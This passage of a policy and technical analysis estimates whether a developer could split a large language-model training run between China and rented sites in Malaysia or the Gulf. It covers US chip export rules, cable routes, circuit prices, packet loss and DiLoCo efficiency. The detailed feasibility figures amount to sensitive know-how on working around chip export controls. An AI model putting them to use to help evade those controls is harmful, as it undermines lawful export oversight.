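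US companies are exempt from this second requirement. An American cloud company can still bring chips to its own datacenter in Johor without a licence if the bureau receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only the licence for the destination, so the remote-access control would still apply if the same company rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer.

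The Gulf states aren't among the five countries, but the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including group D:4, which has long included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The July measure eased access for the Emirati government, so the Emirates may find it easier than their neighbours to buy chips for their own use. But the remote-access control would apply to renting those chips to a Chinese developer, whether the datacenter is in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia.

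Host governments have their own reasons to enforce the rule. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five, and the department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export system. A Gulf state planning large AI datacenters would risk its chip supply by overlooking unlicensed rentals.

### What has happened to rented capacity

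Chinese tenants were already under pressure before the rule took effect. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers.

The rule had much wider effects. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, collects reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary of the article (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

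Many of these reports are second-hand, and none gives the number of chips Chinese developers have lost. Existing tenants have until February, and the operators they rent from may apply for licences. But a developer planning a split run would need the foreign site for months, and few operators could now promise access for that long.

Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be the first specific model to show the effect of the new restrictions. Z.ai had hoped to finish training the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and release it by the end of 2026. The Business Times reports that the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The company was already behind schedule, partly because American developers had become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The delay is therefore not a measure of how much Z.ai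 relied on chips abroad.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running finished models abroad. That would be almost the reverse of the Malaysian job of 2025, and it would leave little reason to split a pretraining run. But large overseas sites for running models would still need licences.

### China's draft controls on sending models abroad

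China's draft export controls of October 2026 may also make split runs harder, because they may restrict sending AI models out of the country. Their effect on training depends on the final wording, particularly on whether it covers the parameters of an unfinished model.

If it does, the type of run would matter a great deal. A developer that trains a model entirely in Malaysia sends data and software out of China and brings the model back, so no model has to leave China. A split run that began in China would require sending a full copy of the model abroad at the start, and again whenever the foreign site had to recover from a long outage. In between, the Chinese site would send its changes to the model at every exchange, perhaps thousands of times in a long run. Reinforcement learning with generating sites abroad would be affected just as much if the training happened in China, because those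 sites need each new version of the model.

A developer could then need a US licence for the chips and Chinese permission for the parameters. The United States no longer has a matching control on model parameters. The November rule formally removed their US export classification, along with most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

### Does distributed training weaken controls on chips?

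Controls on computing power appeal to governments because frontier training has needed a very large number of chips in one place. If a developer can join smaller sites without losing much, no single site has to be unusually large. The experiments provide some evidence that this is possible. Google trained a model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps with almost no waiting, and the nine-site run in China did almost half as much computation as DeepSeek needed for V3. A rule based only on the size of the largest building would be weaker now than in 2023.

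But a split run needs at least as many chips as a run at one site, and more if the compute multiplier is above 1. A run as large as Grok 4's would take about 230,000 H100s for 100 days even without a penalty, or about 300 sites at the licence limit. Nobody has shown that a model can learn efficiently across close to that many sites. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 sites to 64 used eight times the compute and barely improved the model.

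A run with just two sites would be no easier to overlook, because the rented site would have to be large. At an efficiency of 0.85, it must provide more than 15 percent of the total computing power to be worth linking. In a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, that is more than 15,000, about 20 times the licence limit. If they were H100s, the site would draw roughly 20 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Its owner would need a substantial grid connection and many server deliveries, and both leave records whatever training method the tenant uses.

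Counting the chips is harder than finding the buildings. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. By Epoch AI's figure, that is about 15 percent of the power that all of Nvidia's installed AI chips needed at the end of 2024. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The gap also includes ordinary servers. Stronger evidence is that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary machines.

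Chips that disappear from the records before they reach a datacenter weaken the controls whether or not anyone splits a training run. Rented sites are a separate problem because an inspector can find a 20-megawatt datacenter in Johor from its electricity use, but can't tell from that whether the tenant is Chinese or whether the chips are training a language model. The November rule depends on suppliers and operators to find these things out.

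## Network routes from China to Southeast Asia and the Gulf

A developer with the necessary licences would still need a link between its two sites. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, training methods with infrequent data exchange need roughly 3 to 70 Gbps, depending on the method and how much waiting the developer accepts. Telecom companies sell circuits of that capacity on the routes out of Hong Kong and Singapore.

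### Distance and delay

For each route, the table gives the minimum round-trip time over the straight-line distance, at 1 millisecond per 100 km of fibre, and a rough estimate of the round-trip time over real cables.

| Route | Straight line | Minimum round trip | Estimate by cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou to Singapore or Johor | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 37–40 ms |
| Shanghai to Singapore or Johor | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 50–55 ms |
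| Guangzhou to Abu Dhabi | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 105–120 ms |
| Shanghai to Abu Dhabi | 6,500 km | 65 ms | 120–135 ms |
| Guangzhou to Riyadh | 6,700 km | 67 ms | 115–130 ms |
| Shanghai to Riyadh | 7,200 km | 72 ms | 130–145 ms |

The Southeast Asian estimates start from round-trip times that PCCW Global, a Hong Kong carrier, gives for two cables it sells (Hawkes, 2025, *Sustaining the demand for AI in Asia*). Hong Kong to Singapore takes 35 or 36 milliseconds, compared with a minimum of 26. Starting from nearby Guangzhou adds only 1 or 2 milliseconds, while starting from Shanghai adds at least 12.

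The Gulf estimates are less certain. A submarine cable from China to Abu Dhabi has to go south past Singapore and around India, because the straight line between them crosses the Himalayas. The shortest sea route from Hong Kong is about 8,600 km, and cables rarely follow it.

None of these delays would trouble a DiLoCo run.

### Cables to Singapore and the Gulf

Three large cables between China and Singapore have opened since late 2024:

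| Cable | In service | Design capacity | Landing points in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Direct Cable (ADC) | November 2024 | over 160 Tbps | Hong Kong, Guangdong |
| Southeast Asia-Japan Cable 2 (SJC2) | July 2025 | over 126 Tbps | Hong Kong, mainland |
| Southeast Asia-Hainan-Hong Kong (SEA-H2X) | July 2026 | over 200 Tbps | Hong Kong, Hainan |

TeleInfoToday reports the Guangdong landing, and w.media's *SJC2 goes live linking Singapore, HK, China and Japan* (2025) gives SJC2's capacity. China Mobile (2026), the largest investor in SEA-H2X, has more than 100 Tbps of the cable's capacity to itself. It advertises a "30-millisecond-level" network between China and Southeast Asia, which roughly matches the estimate for Guangzhou.

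A fourth cable, the Asia Link Cable, may have more capacity than any of these. Borneotribun's *Asia Link Cable Becomes Highest-Capacity Hong Kong–Singapore Subsea Route* (2026) puts it at more than 325 Tbps. The cable reached Hong Kong in May 2026 but may not be carrying traffic yet.

A cable's design capacity is the most it could carry with all its equipment installed, and many customers and countries share that capacity. A 100 Gbps circuit would still take only about 0.02 percent of the three cables' combined design capacity.

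Data going to the Gulf has to continue from Singapore on another cable. China Mobile plans to connect SEA-H2X to older systems, including SEA-ME-WE 5 and PEACE, to form a route to the Middle East and Europe. Where the cables land affects the risk. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that most cables to the United Arab Emirates land at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz. Most of Saudi Arabia's international capacity arrives on its Red Sea coast.

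A circuit from Singapore to Abu Dhabi can therefore avoid both the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. A circuit to Riyadh could also land at Fujairah and continue overland. Land networks connect the Emirates to their neighbours, and Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar to Saudi Arabia. Mauldin warns that these networks may not have enough capacity to replace the submarine cables.

PCCW Global and three partners have also agreed to work on AAE-2, which would link Hong Kong and Singapore to Italy, with overland sections in Thailand, the Arabian Peninsula and Egypt. The agreement was only a memorandum of understanding when Hawkes described it in June 2025.

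### Leasing a circuit

A customer that needs guaranteed bandwidth can lease a *wavelength*, one colour of light in a fibre, which carries a fixed 10, 100 or 400 Gbps that no other customer shares. Most published prices come from TeleGeography, a telecom research firm. *Customers Are Consuming More Bandwidth Than Ever* (Boudreau, 2025) gives median prices for the end of 2024. A 100 Gbps circuit between Johannesburg and London cost $32,272 a month, 5.9 times as much as one between London and New York, so the London–New York price was about $5,500.

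Asian routes cost more than the London–New York route. According to TeleGeography's *From Clickbait to Reality*, a circuit between Marseille and Singapore cost roughly $25,000 a month, about 4.5 times the London–New York price. *APG Cable Pricing*, a broker's offer from March 2025, quotes $15,500 a month for 100 Gbps between Singapore and Japan on a one-year contract. A circuit between Hong Kong and Singapore should cost less, because the distance is about half that between Japan and Singapore.

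Larger circuits cost only slightly less per Gbps. In *400G*, Schult (2026) found that a 400 Gbps circuit cost 3.8 times as much as a 100 Gbps circuit between London and New York and 3.9 times as much between Los Angeles and Tokyo. At those ratios, 400 Gbps between Singapore and Japan would cost about $60,000 a month. Schult notes that carriers sell fewer 400 Gbps circuits in Asia than in the United States and Europe, so a developer might have to lease four 100 Gbps circuits instead.

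*IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that for ordinary internet connections in Singapore, a 100 Gbps port costs six times as much as a 10 Gbps port. If the same ratio applies to circuits between Singapore and Japan, a rough estimate for a 10 Gbps circuit is $2,600 a month.

These are small sums for a large training run. If the rented site has 10,000 chips, a $15,500 circuit costs $1.55 per chip per month. Lockstep training of V3 at 10 seconds per step would need 1.1 Tbps, or 11 such circuits, which would cost about $17 per chip per month. Finding that many circuits and keeping them nearly free of packet loss would be a bigger obstacle than price, and nobody has tested lockstep training over this distance.

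The prices leave out installation and the local connections at each end. TeleGeography's figures are also for *unprotected* circuits, which have no automatic backup if the cable breaks.

None of the prices includes the section inside mainland China. *Characterizing Transnational Internet Performance and the Great Bottleneck of China* (Zhu, Man and colleagues, 2020) reports that China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile provided 98.5 percent of the mainland's international bandwidth, and that foreign carriers connected to them outside the mainland. A developer would probably have to buy the mainland section from one of these three, with much less competition than on the route between Hong Kong and Singapore.

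### How delay and packet loss limit a connection

Delay can still slow the exchange indirectly. TCP, the protocol that most internet software uses to deliver data reliably, limits the data in transit much as NVIDIA's network card does. Keeping a link full requires:

data in flight = bandwidth × round trip

A connection needs an 88-megabyte buffer to fill a 10 Gbps circuit with a 70-millisecond round trip. A 16-megabyte buffer would limit the connection to 1.8 Gbps, however fast the circuit.

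Lost packets impose a second limit. The classic version of TCP treats each loss as a sign of congestion and halves its sending rate. It then speeds up a little with every round trip, so recovery takes longer on a longer route. The average speed works out at about:

throughput ≈ 1.22 × segment size ÷ (round trip × √loss rate)

A segment is the data in one packet, normally 1,460 bytes or 11,680 bits. With a round trip of 70 milliseconds and a loss rate of 0.01 percent (one packet in 10,000), the calculation is:

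1.22 × 11,680 ÷ (0.07 × 0.01) ≈ 20 million bits per second

One connection would therefore carry about 20 Mbps, even on a 100 Gbps circuit. Halving the round-trip time would double the speed. A single connection with a 70-millisecond round trip could reach 10 Gbps only if the link lost no more than one packet in about 2.4 billion, or one every 47 minutes.

Parallel connections help because a lost packet slows only the connection it belongs to. At this loss rate, 500 connections could together carry 10 Gbps. This works well when link faults cause random losses. If congestion causes the losses, extra connections worsen it and take capacity from other users.

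Newer protocols also help. CUBIC, now the usual version of TCP on servers, regains speed faster after a loss on long routes. BBR, developed at Google, estimates how much the link can carry and doesn't slow down at every loss. Software can also send redundant packets so that the receiver can reconstruct missing ones without waiting for another round trip.

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that packet loss and intermittent connections can cut off a transfer midway, leaving the sites' copies of the model incompletely synchronised. They trained small models across several universities with a system designed for long-distance links that fail regularly. The software for a cross-border run would likewise need to resume interrupted transfers and check that the whole update had arrived before merging it.

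### The public internet at China's border

Packet loss on the public internet into mainland China has been far higher than 0.01 percent. Zhu and colleagues measured it for 53 days in 2019 between 17 servers abroad and 17 machines in Chinese cities. Daily average loss was typically between 5 and 15 percent, with peaks of 10 to 50 percent.

At 10 percent loss and a 70-millisecond round-trip time, the TCP formula gives 0.6 Mbps per connection, and real connections can be slower because they sometimes stop sending and wait. Measured speeds were similarly low, with more than 70 percent of the pairs spending over five hours a day below 1 Mbps. Connections within China had no such slowdowns. On international connections, cloud servers with faster networking did no better than ordinary servers.

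Nearly all the lost packets were travelling into China. This loss would slow a split pretraining run, in which each site sends the other equally large updates. It would slow reinforcement learning less if the developer updated the model in China and generated attempts abroad, because the large transfers would then leave China.

Hong Kong was the exception, with no slowdowns on its connections to the rest of the world and only about three hours of slowdowns a day on those to the mainland. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the losses to routers inside China that belonged to Chinese carriers. The slowdowns followed a daily pattern and affected all types of traffic, which suggests a shortage of capacity rather than censorship.

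Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more recent baseline measurement for *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*. They downloaded a 50-megabyte file from the American network company Cloudflare to a server in Beijing every hour for a week in April 2025. The median speed was 64 Mbps, but in the slowest hour of the day it was 7 Mbps. A copy of V3 would take almost two days at the first speed and 17 days at the second. Many parallel connections could carry more than this single download, but a ninefold swing within a day would make the exchanges very hard to plan.

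The border firewall can also interrupt traffic completely. On 20 August 2025, it broke all connections on port 443, which secure websites use, for about 74 minutes, according to *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025). Any exchange using that port would have failed until the block ended.

Outside China, the public internet is often nearly as fast as a private network. *Saving Private WAN* (2024) compared the two over 12 months of traffic to a conferencing service's datacenters and found that the internet was faster, or no more than 10 milliseconds slower, in about 58 percent of cases. The main reason to lease a circuit for a training run is therefore steady bandwidth rather than shorter delay.

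The public internet isn't cheaper at this scale. Boudreau's 2026 median price for a 100 Gbps connection in Hong Kong is $0.25 per Mbps, or $25,000 a month for the full capacity. That is more than the broker's price for a private circuit between Singapore and Japan, and the connection doesn't guarantee a speed into the mainland.

### Cable cuts and repairs

A leased circuit avoids the congestion, but it stops working if its cable breaks and the carrier has no other route for it. Cables suffer about 200 faults a year worldwide, mostly because of anchors and fishing, according to Mauldin. A single repair can take weeks, and in the Red Sea it has taken months:

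| Damaged cables | Date of damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| AAE-1 | December 2024 | 7 April 2025 |
| PEACE | 4 March 2025 | By 26 March 2025 |
| SMW4, IMEWE and two others | September 2025 | Three after five months; the fourth still out of service in March 2026 |

The first two rows come from Gulf News (2025), which estimated that repairs to the September damage would take only two to six weeks. Kentik (2025), a network monitoring company, identified the other two cables as EIG and FALCON and said the most likely cause was a ship's anchor. Houthi attacks and permit disputes have made it difficult for repair ships to work in the southern Red Sea.

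The September cuts to Red Sea cables slowed connections in several countries, including India and Pakistan (Fortune, 2025). Customers of both Emirati operators noticed the slowdown (Alomar, 2025). Microsoft's cloud customers had longer delays for about a day, until the company rerouted their traffic (The Maritime Executive, 2025). A DiLoCo run could easily tolerate the longer delay if the new route had enough bandwidth.

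The damage was near Jeddah, on the opposite side of Arabia from Fujairah, so a circuit from Singapore to Abu Dhabi wouldn't normally pass there. A circuit to Riyadh routed via the Red Sea coast might have passed there, and without a backup it could have been out of service for five months, longer than many training runs last.

By March 2026, fighting in the Gulf region had damaged datacenters in the Emirates and Bahrain. Losing a datacenter is worse for a training run than losing a cable. The cables through the Strait of Hormuz are also at risk because they all run close together in Omani waters, and only one of the five repair ships responsible for the Gulf was inside it at the time. Iranian officials said in October that they had plans to target cables there, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran's threat to Gulf undersea cables* (2026). In November, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering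 over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four vessels that had slowed, circled and switched off their tracking systems near important cables. Neither the threats nor the ship movements amount to a confirmed cable cut.

The best-documented problem on the South China Sea routes is the difficulty of laying new cables. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) attributes years of delay to Chinese permits. SJC2 was planned for late 2020 but didn't open until July 2025, and the builders of another cable, Apricot, intend to route it east of the Philippines to avoid the area. Existing cables can also be unreliable. The broker offering the APG circuit called its uptime poor and advised buyers to lease a backup on a different cable.

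A circuit that fails for three weeks in a year, as PEACE did in 2025, is available 94 percent of the time, well below the 99 percent assumed earlier for a link between sites. With a second such circuit as a backup, at least one would work 99.7 percent of the time if their failures were independent. But four cables failed together in September 2025, and the broker notes that one landing station may serve eight or more cables. The backup would therefore need a different sea route and different landing stations.

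## An estimate for a run split between China and Malaysia or the Gulf

Even with a circuit and a separate backup, a developer still has to decide whether linking its two sites is worthwhile. Nobody has published a training run across China's border, so an estimate has to borrow its inputs from runs elsewhere:

| Run | Sites and chips | Distance | Link | Utilisation or relative speed | Evidence on learning |
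|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2 sites, 1,536 chips each | 1,000 km | not published | over 96% of single-site speed | exchange at every step, so no penalty expected |
| China Telecom, 177B | 2 sites, 1,024 chips in all | 500 km loop | 3,200 Gbps | 97–99% of single-site speed | exchange at every step, so no penalty expected |
| Google, 12B | 8 learners in 4 US regions | not published | 2–5 Gbps | about 100% | no scores published |
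| Chinese nine-site run, 100B | 9 sites, about 1,100 chips each | not published | 10–25 Gbps per connection | about 94% | benchmarks, plus mixed results in a 14B test |
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | up to 14 machines with 8 chips each, in up to 8 datacenters | three continents | 0.5–4 Gbps | 83% worldwide, 96% within the US | benchmarks only |
| Covenant-72B | up to 20 sites, usually 8 chips each | not published | up to 0.5 Gbps, as reported | 94.5% | benchmarks only |
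| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines | not published | home and office internet | 63% of centralised speed | loss close to a centralised run |
| DiLoCoX, 107B | 160 chips in all | emulated | 1 Gbps | 70–100%, estimated | loss 8% higher after a short run |
| DiLoCo scaling study, 10B | 2 copies | none | none | not measured | same loss as one copy |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 4B | 2 copies | none | none | simulated | loss about 0.4% higher |

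### What the runs contribute and where they disagree

NVIDIA's Nemotron run is the best guide to lockstep training over a real long-distance link, but that link spanned less than half the 2,600 km between Guangzhou and Johor. Meta's testbed, described by Li and colleagues, simulates distance with spools of fibre and reaches only 500 km.

Google's 12-billion-parameter run is the evidence that training can continue without waiting for an exchange to finish. The nine-site run in China shows what happens when sites are larger and training pauses during each exchange. Its newly built site had about one failure a day. INTELLECT-1 shows how much a poor connection can vary.

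The published utilisation figures for INTELLECT-1's global ring differ only slightly. The exchange times from Jaghouar and colleagues give 79 to 83 percent, and Lidin and colleagues put it at 82 percent.

The estimate does not use Google's 20-fold speedup, because the baseline in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* was lockstep training over links far too slow to support it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly describes the figure as a gain over asynchronous training.

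The disagreement about learning matters much more. Charles and colleagues fitted two kinds of formula to the same experiments, and they give different compute multipliers for a second site. Separate formulas for one and two copies imply about 1.05 for a dense model with 32 billion parameters, although rounding in the published exponents allows anything from 1.0 to 1.1. A joint formula covers all numbers of copies, M, and all model sizes, N:

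loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

This implies a multiplier of about 1.18 for two copies at any model size, because the formula can't represent a penalty that shrinks as models grow. Epoch AI extends its multiplier of 1.5 for eight copies to about 6 for 10,000, which it calls a naive extrapolation. The same extrapolation gives 1.14 for two copies.

The estimate uses three values:

- **Low, 1.0:** the result for two copies of a 10-billion-parameter model.
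- **Middle, 1.1:** the result of Streaming DiLoCo's largest two-site test, which used 4-bit values, overlap and an exchange every 100 steps.
- **High, 1.5:** Epoch AI's figure for eight copies, used here as an allowance for a model far larger than any in the controlled tests.

### A trillion-parameter example

The following figures are calculated, not measured. The example is a mixture-of-experts model about as large as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. It trains on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million, close to the 63 million that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's V3. The developer has computing power equal to 8,000 H100s, half in China and half abroad, running at 35 percent MFU.

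Without any delay from distance, the time works out as follows:

1. A step takes 6 × 32 billion × 60 million operations, or 1.15 × 10¹⁹.
2. At 35 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak, 8,000 chips perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a step takes 4.2 seconds.
3. The run has 500,000 steps and takes 24 days.

The complete run needs 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as V3 but about a hundredth as many as Grok 4. It is large for a developer with limited access to chips, but far smaller than frontier runs.

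A full gradient at 2 bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes. Rounding to 4 bits reduces an exchange to 0.5 terabytes. The table shows how long the two sites would compute and send data in each round:

| Exchange | Link | Computing | Sending | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit | 100 Gbps | 4.2 s | 160 s | 2.5% |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 100 Gbps | 416 s | 40 s | 91% |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 10 Gbps | 416 s | 400 s | 51% |
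| Every 100 steps, 4-bit, with overlap | 10 Gbps | 416 s | 400 s, hidden | 100% |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit | 10 Gbps | 2,080 s | 400 s | 84% |

Exchanging data at every step would make the run about 39 times slower, so it would take two and a half years instead of 24 days. Fully overlapping that exchange with computation would require at least 3.8 Tbps of bandwidth, or 39 circuits of 100 Gbps each.

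These utilisation figures are computing time divided by total time. For the simulation of V3 by Charles and colleagues, with an exchange every 100 steps, this formula gives 45, 75 and 93 percent at link speeds for which they report 50, 80 and 95 percent. It therefore slightly underestimates utilisation.

### What has to go right with overlap

On the 10 Gbps link, overlap raises utilisation from 51 percent to 100, but only just. The minimum link speed for hiding the exchange is:

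bandwidth = bits per parameter × total parameters ÷ (steps between exchanges × length of a step)

This gives 9.6 Gbps. If the circuit delivered only 8 Gbps of useful data, each exchange would take 500 seconds and utilisation would fall to 83 percent. Exchanging every 125 steps would fix this, but the model might learn slightly less well.

The delay before each update arrives would be acceptable. If the software divided the model into 24 equal fragments, each would take 17 seconds, or four training steps, to cross the link. Streaming DiLoCo recommends a delay of no more than five steps.

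Decoupled DiLoCo would need a faster link because it sends every fragment once every 24 steps. The link would have to carry 0.5 terabytes every 100 seconds, or 40 Gbps. Google's simulated figures imply about half that, apparently because the simulation allows two steps to send each fragment even though a new fragment leaves at every step.

The sites also need enough processing power to prepare and apply the updates. In INTELLECT-1, this took each machine 5 to 10 seconds for 10 billion parameters. If 500 machines at each site shared the work, a trillion parameters would take a second or two. The 16 central servers in the nine-site Chinese run took 110 seconds for 100 billion parameters. At that rate, they would need about 18 minutes for the example's trillion parameters, far longer than a round.

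Rounding the updates that sites exchange can also raise the loss. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites training a toy network of 22,000 parameters and exchanging updates through a central hub. With 4-bit updates, the loss was 1.8 percent higher after 40 rounds but 86 percent higher after 640, because the copies of the model gradually diverged. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites. The trillion-parameter run has 5,000 rounds, so its software would need to keep the two copies identical after every exchange.

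### Malaysia compared with the Gulf

Distance itself makes almost no difference. A round trip takes about 40 to 55 milliseconds between China and Johor and 105 to 145 milliseconds between China and the Gulf. Even without overlap, the longer delay would add about a tenth of a second to a round of nearly seven minutes.

Capacity and reliability matter more. The estimate assumes a 100 Gbps circuit to Malaysia and a 10 Gbps circuit to the Gulf. The Gulf figure is cautious because the data has to continue from Singapore on a second cable, and there is no published price for the whole route. Both cases use 4-bit values, an exchange every 100 steps, and full overlap.

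If the link is down 1 percent of the time and the home site keeps training, the run loses about half a percent of its chip time. Restarting the foreign site takes longer, because it may have to fetch the parameters and AdamW's running averages from China. These total 6 terabytes, which take 8 minutes to transfer at 100 Gbps or 80 minutes at 10 Gbps. With one such restart a day, the run loses about 1 percent of its chip time to link outages and restarts for Malaysia and 3 percent for the Gulf.

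Decoupled DiLoCo allows only 24 steps, or 100 seconds in this example, for this transfer before the healthy site has to wait. Finishing the transfer in that time would take 480 Gbps. The estimate therefore assumes that the home site continues without waiting and the foreign site joins a later round.

Each split run's efficiency below is relative to a run on the same 8,000 chips at one site. It excludes the ordinary failures that a single-site run would also have.

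| Compute multiplier | Malaysia | Gulf | Gulf with a one-week cable outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.99 (24 days) | 0.97 (25 days) | 0.85 (28 days) |
| 1.1 | 0.90 (27 days) | 0.88 (27 days) | 0.79 (30 days) |
| 1.5 | 0.66 (36 days) | 0.64 (37 days) | 0.62 (39 days) |

In the outage case, the home site trains alone for a week and the developer discards any work done abroad in that time. With the middle multiplier, this adds three days to the run. If both sites stopped, the outage would add seven days. A week is optimistic for a cable repair. With a three-week outage, the run would take about 36 days, less than the 48 days the home site would need alone.

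A slow backup link wouldn't help much. At 1 Gbps, one exchange would take more than an hour, or about 960 training steps. In small runs reported in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 18.65 with an exchange every 100 steps and 28.17 with one every 1,000.

The outage figures include lost chip time but not any harm to learning, and the evidence on that harm is weak. In Reddy's toy experiment, when sites missed 21 to 25 percent of rounds, the final loss was 6.7 percent higher with short outages and 15.9 percent higher with long ones. The week without a link is a similar share of the Gulf run. But in a single short test with a 70-million-parameter language model, missing 20 percent of rounds raised the loss by about 2 percent whether the outages were short or long. Every site in these simulations missed rounds, while the home site in the example would never stop.

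### How far the example goes beyond the tests

Several inputs come from much smaller experiments:

| Input | Largest relevant test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in a controlled two-site comparison | 1.2 × 10²² operations | 480 times as much |
| Compute in any run with infrequent exchanges | 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations | 4 times as much |
| Model size in any such run | 107 billion parameters | 9 times as large |
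| Active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model | 3.8 billion | 8 times as many |
| Average chips per site with infrequent exchanges | about 1,100 | 3.6 times as many |
| Training tokens per active parameter | about 650 | 940 |
| Length of an outage | about 8 rounds | about 1,450 rounds |
| A site on each side of China's border | no published test | one in China, one abroad |

The compute multiplier is the most uncertain of these extrapolations, because the controlled comparisons were very small and used dense models. Google's mixture-of-experts tests are encouraging, but their benchmarks can't distinguish a multiplier of 1.0 from 1.1.

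The amount of training text is less of a worry. Charles and colleagues trained models on up to 320 tokens per parameter, 16 times the usual 20, without retuning their settings, and DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training. Google's 2-billion-parameter model was trained on about 650 tokens per parameter.

The number of exchanges is within the tested range, since Covenant-72B had 6,190. The example processes 6 billion tokens in each round between exchanges, close to the nine-site Chinese run's figure of about 5.8 billion. That run had no single-site comparison, so it shows that rounds this long are workable but not how much they reduce learning.

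### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle multiplier and changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Efficiency at 100 Gbps | Efficiency at 10 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Exchange 16-bit gradients at every step | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Multiplier of 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Multiplier of 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| No overlap | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 16-bit values | 0.90 | 0.23 |
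| 3 trillion total parameters, with the same number active | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Twice as many chips | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| One-week outage, home site continues | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| One-week outage, both sites stop | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Round trip of 145 ms instead of 40 ms | 0.90 | 0.88 |

How often the sites exchange data has by far the largest effect on efficiency. Once they exchange only every 100 steps, the most important input depends on the link. A 100 Gbps circuit has so much spare capacity that raising the compute multiplier to 1.5 lowers efficiency more than any other change in the table.

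With a 10 Gbps circuit, the exchange already takes up almost the whole round, so sending more data or shortening the steps leaves chips idle. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, would need about 29 Gbps to fit each exchange within a round if everything else stayed the same. Judging by internet port prices in Singapore, a circuit with ten times the capacity costs about six times as much, but that is still small compared with the cost of leaving thousands of chips idle.

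Exchanging every 500 steps is a poor substitute for overlap. It gives 84 percent utilisation at 10 Gbps, or an efficiency of 0.74 after interruptions if the multiplier stays at 1.1, but the multiplier would probably rise. In OpenDiLoCo's four-site test, the multiplier was about 1.9 with a 500-step interval, which would reduce the efficiency to 0.43. That test had fewer than 90 exchanges and the example would have 1,000, so 1.9 is probably too high for two sites.

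### When linking beats the larger site alone

If the larger site has a share s of the developer's chips, linking the sites speeds up the run only if the split run's efficiency, E, is higher than that share:

**E > s**

The table applies the rule to three ways of dividing the 8,000 chips, with overlap and a 100 Gbps link:

| Split | Larger site alone | Speed gain, multiplier 1.0 | Multiplier 1.1 | Multiplier 1.5 | Highest multiplier worth accepting |
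|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 48 days | +98% | +80% | +32% | 1.98 |
| 80/20 | 30 days | +25% | +13% | −17% | 1.25 |
| 95/5 | 25 days | +5% | −4% | −30% | 1.05 |

With equal sites, linking is faster even with the high multiplier. With an 80/20 split, whether to link depends on a multiplier that nobody has measured at this scale. With a 95/5 split, even a perfect link would save only about a day.

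The controlled tests used equal copies, so the multipliers for unequal sites are a further extrapolation. A site with 5 percent of the chips would have little weight in the average, which might reduce the penalty below 1.1. But the developer would have little reason to test this, because the possible gain is so small.

The rule also assumes that the smaller site's chips would otherwise sit idle. Usually they could do something else. If each of those chips would be worth a fraction v as much on another job as on an undivided training run, the condition becomes:

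**E > s + v × (1 − s)**

At the middle multiplier, an equal split is worthwhile only if v is below about 0.8, and an 80/20 split only if v is below about 0.5. A developer's v could easily be above either limit if it has useful experiments waiting for chips.

### Training abroad, or moving only reinforcement learning

A developer could instead run the whole job at the foreign site. The 4,000 chips there would take 48 days, leaving the home chips free for other work. Renting 8,000 chips in one place would cut this to 24 days. Matching the split run's 27 days would take about 7,200 rented chips, so the 4,000 chips in China do the work of about 3,200 more rented chips.

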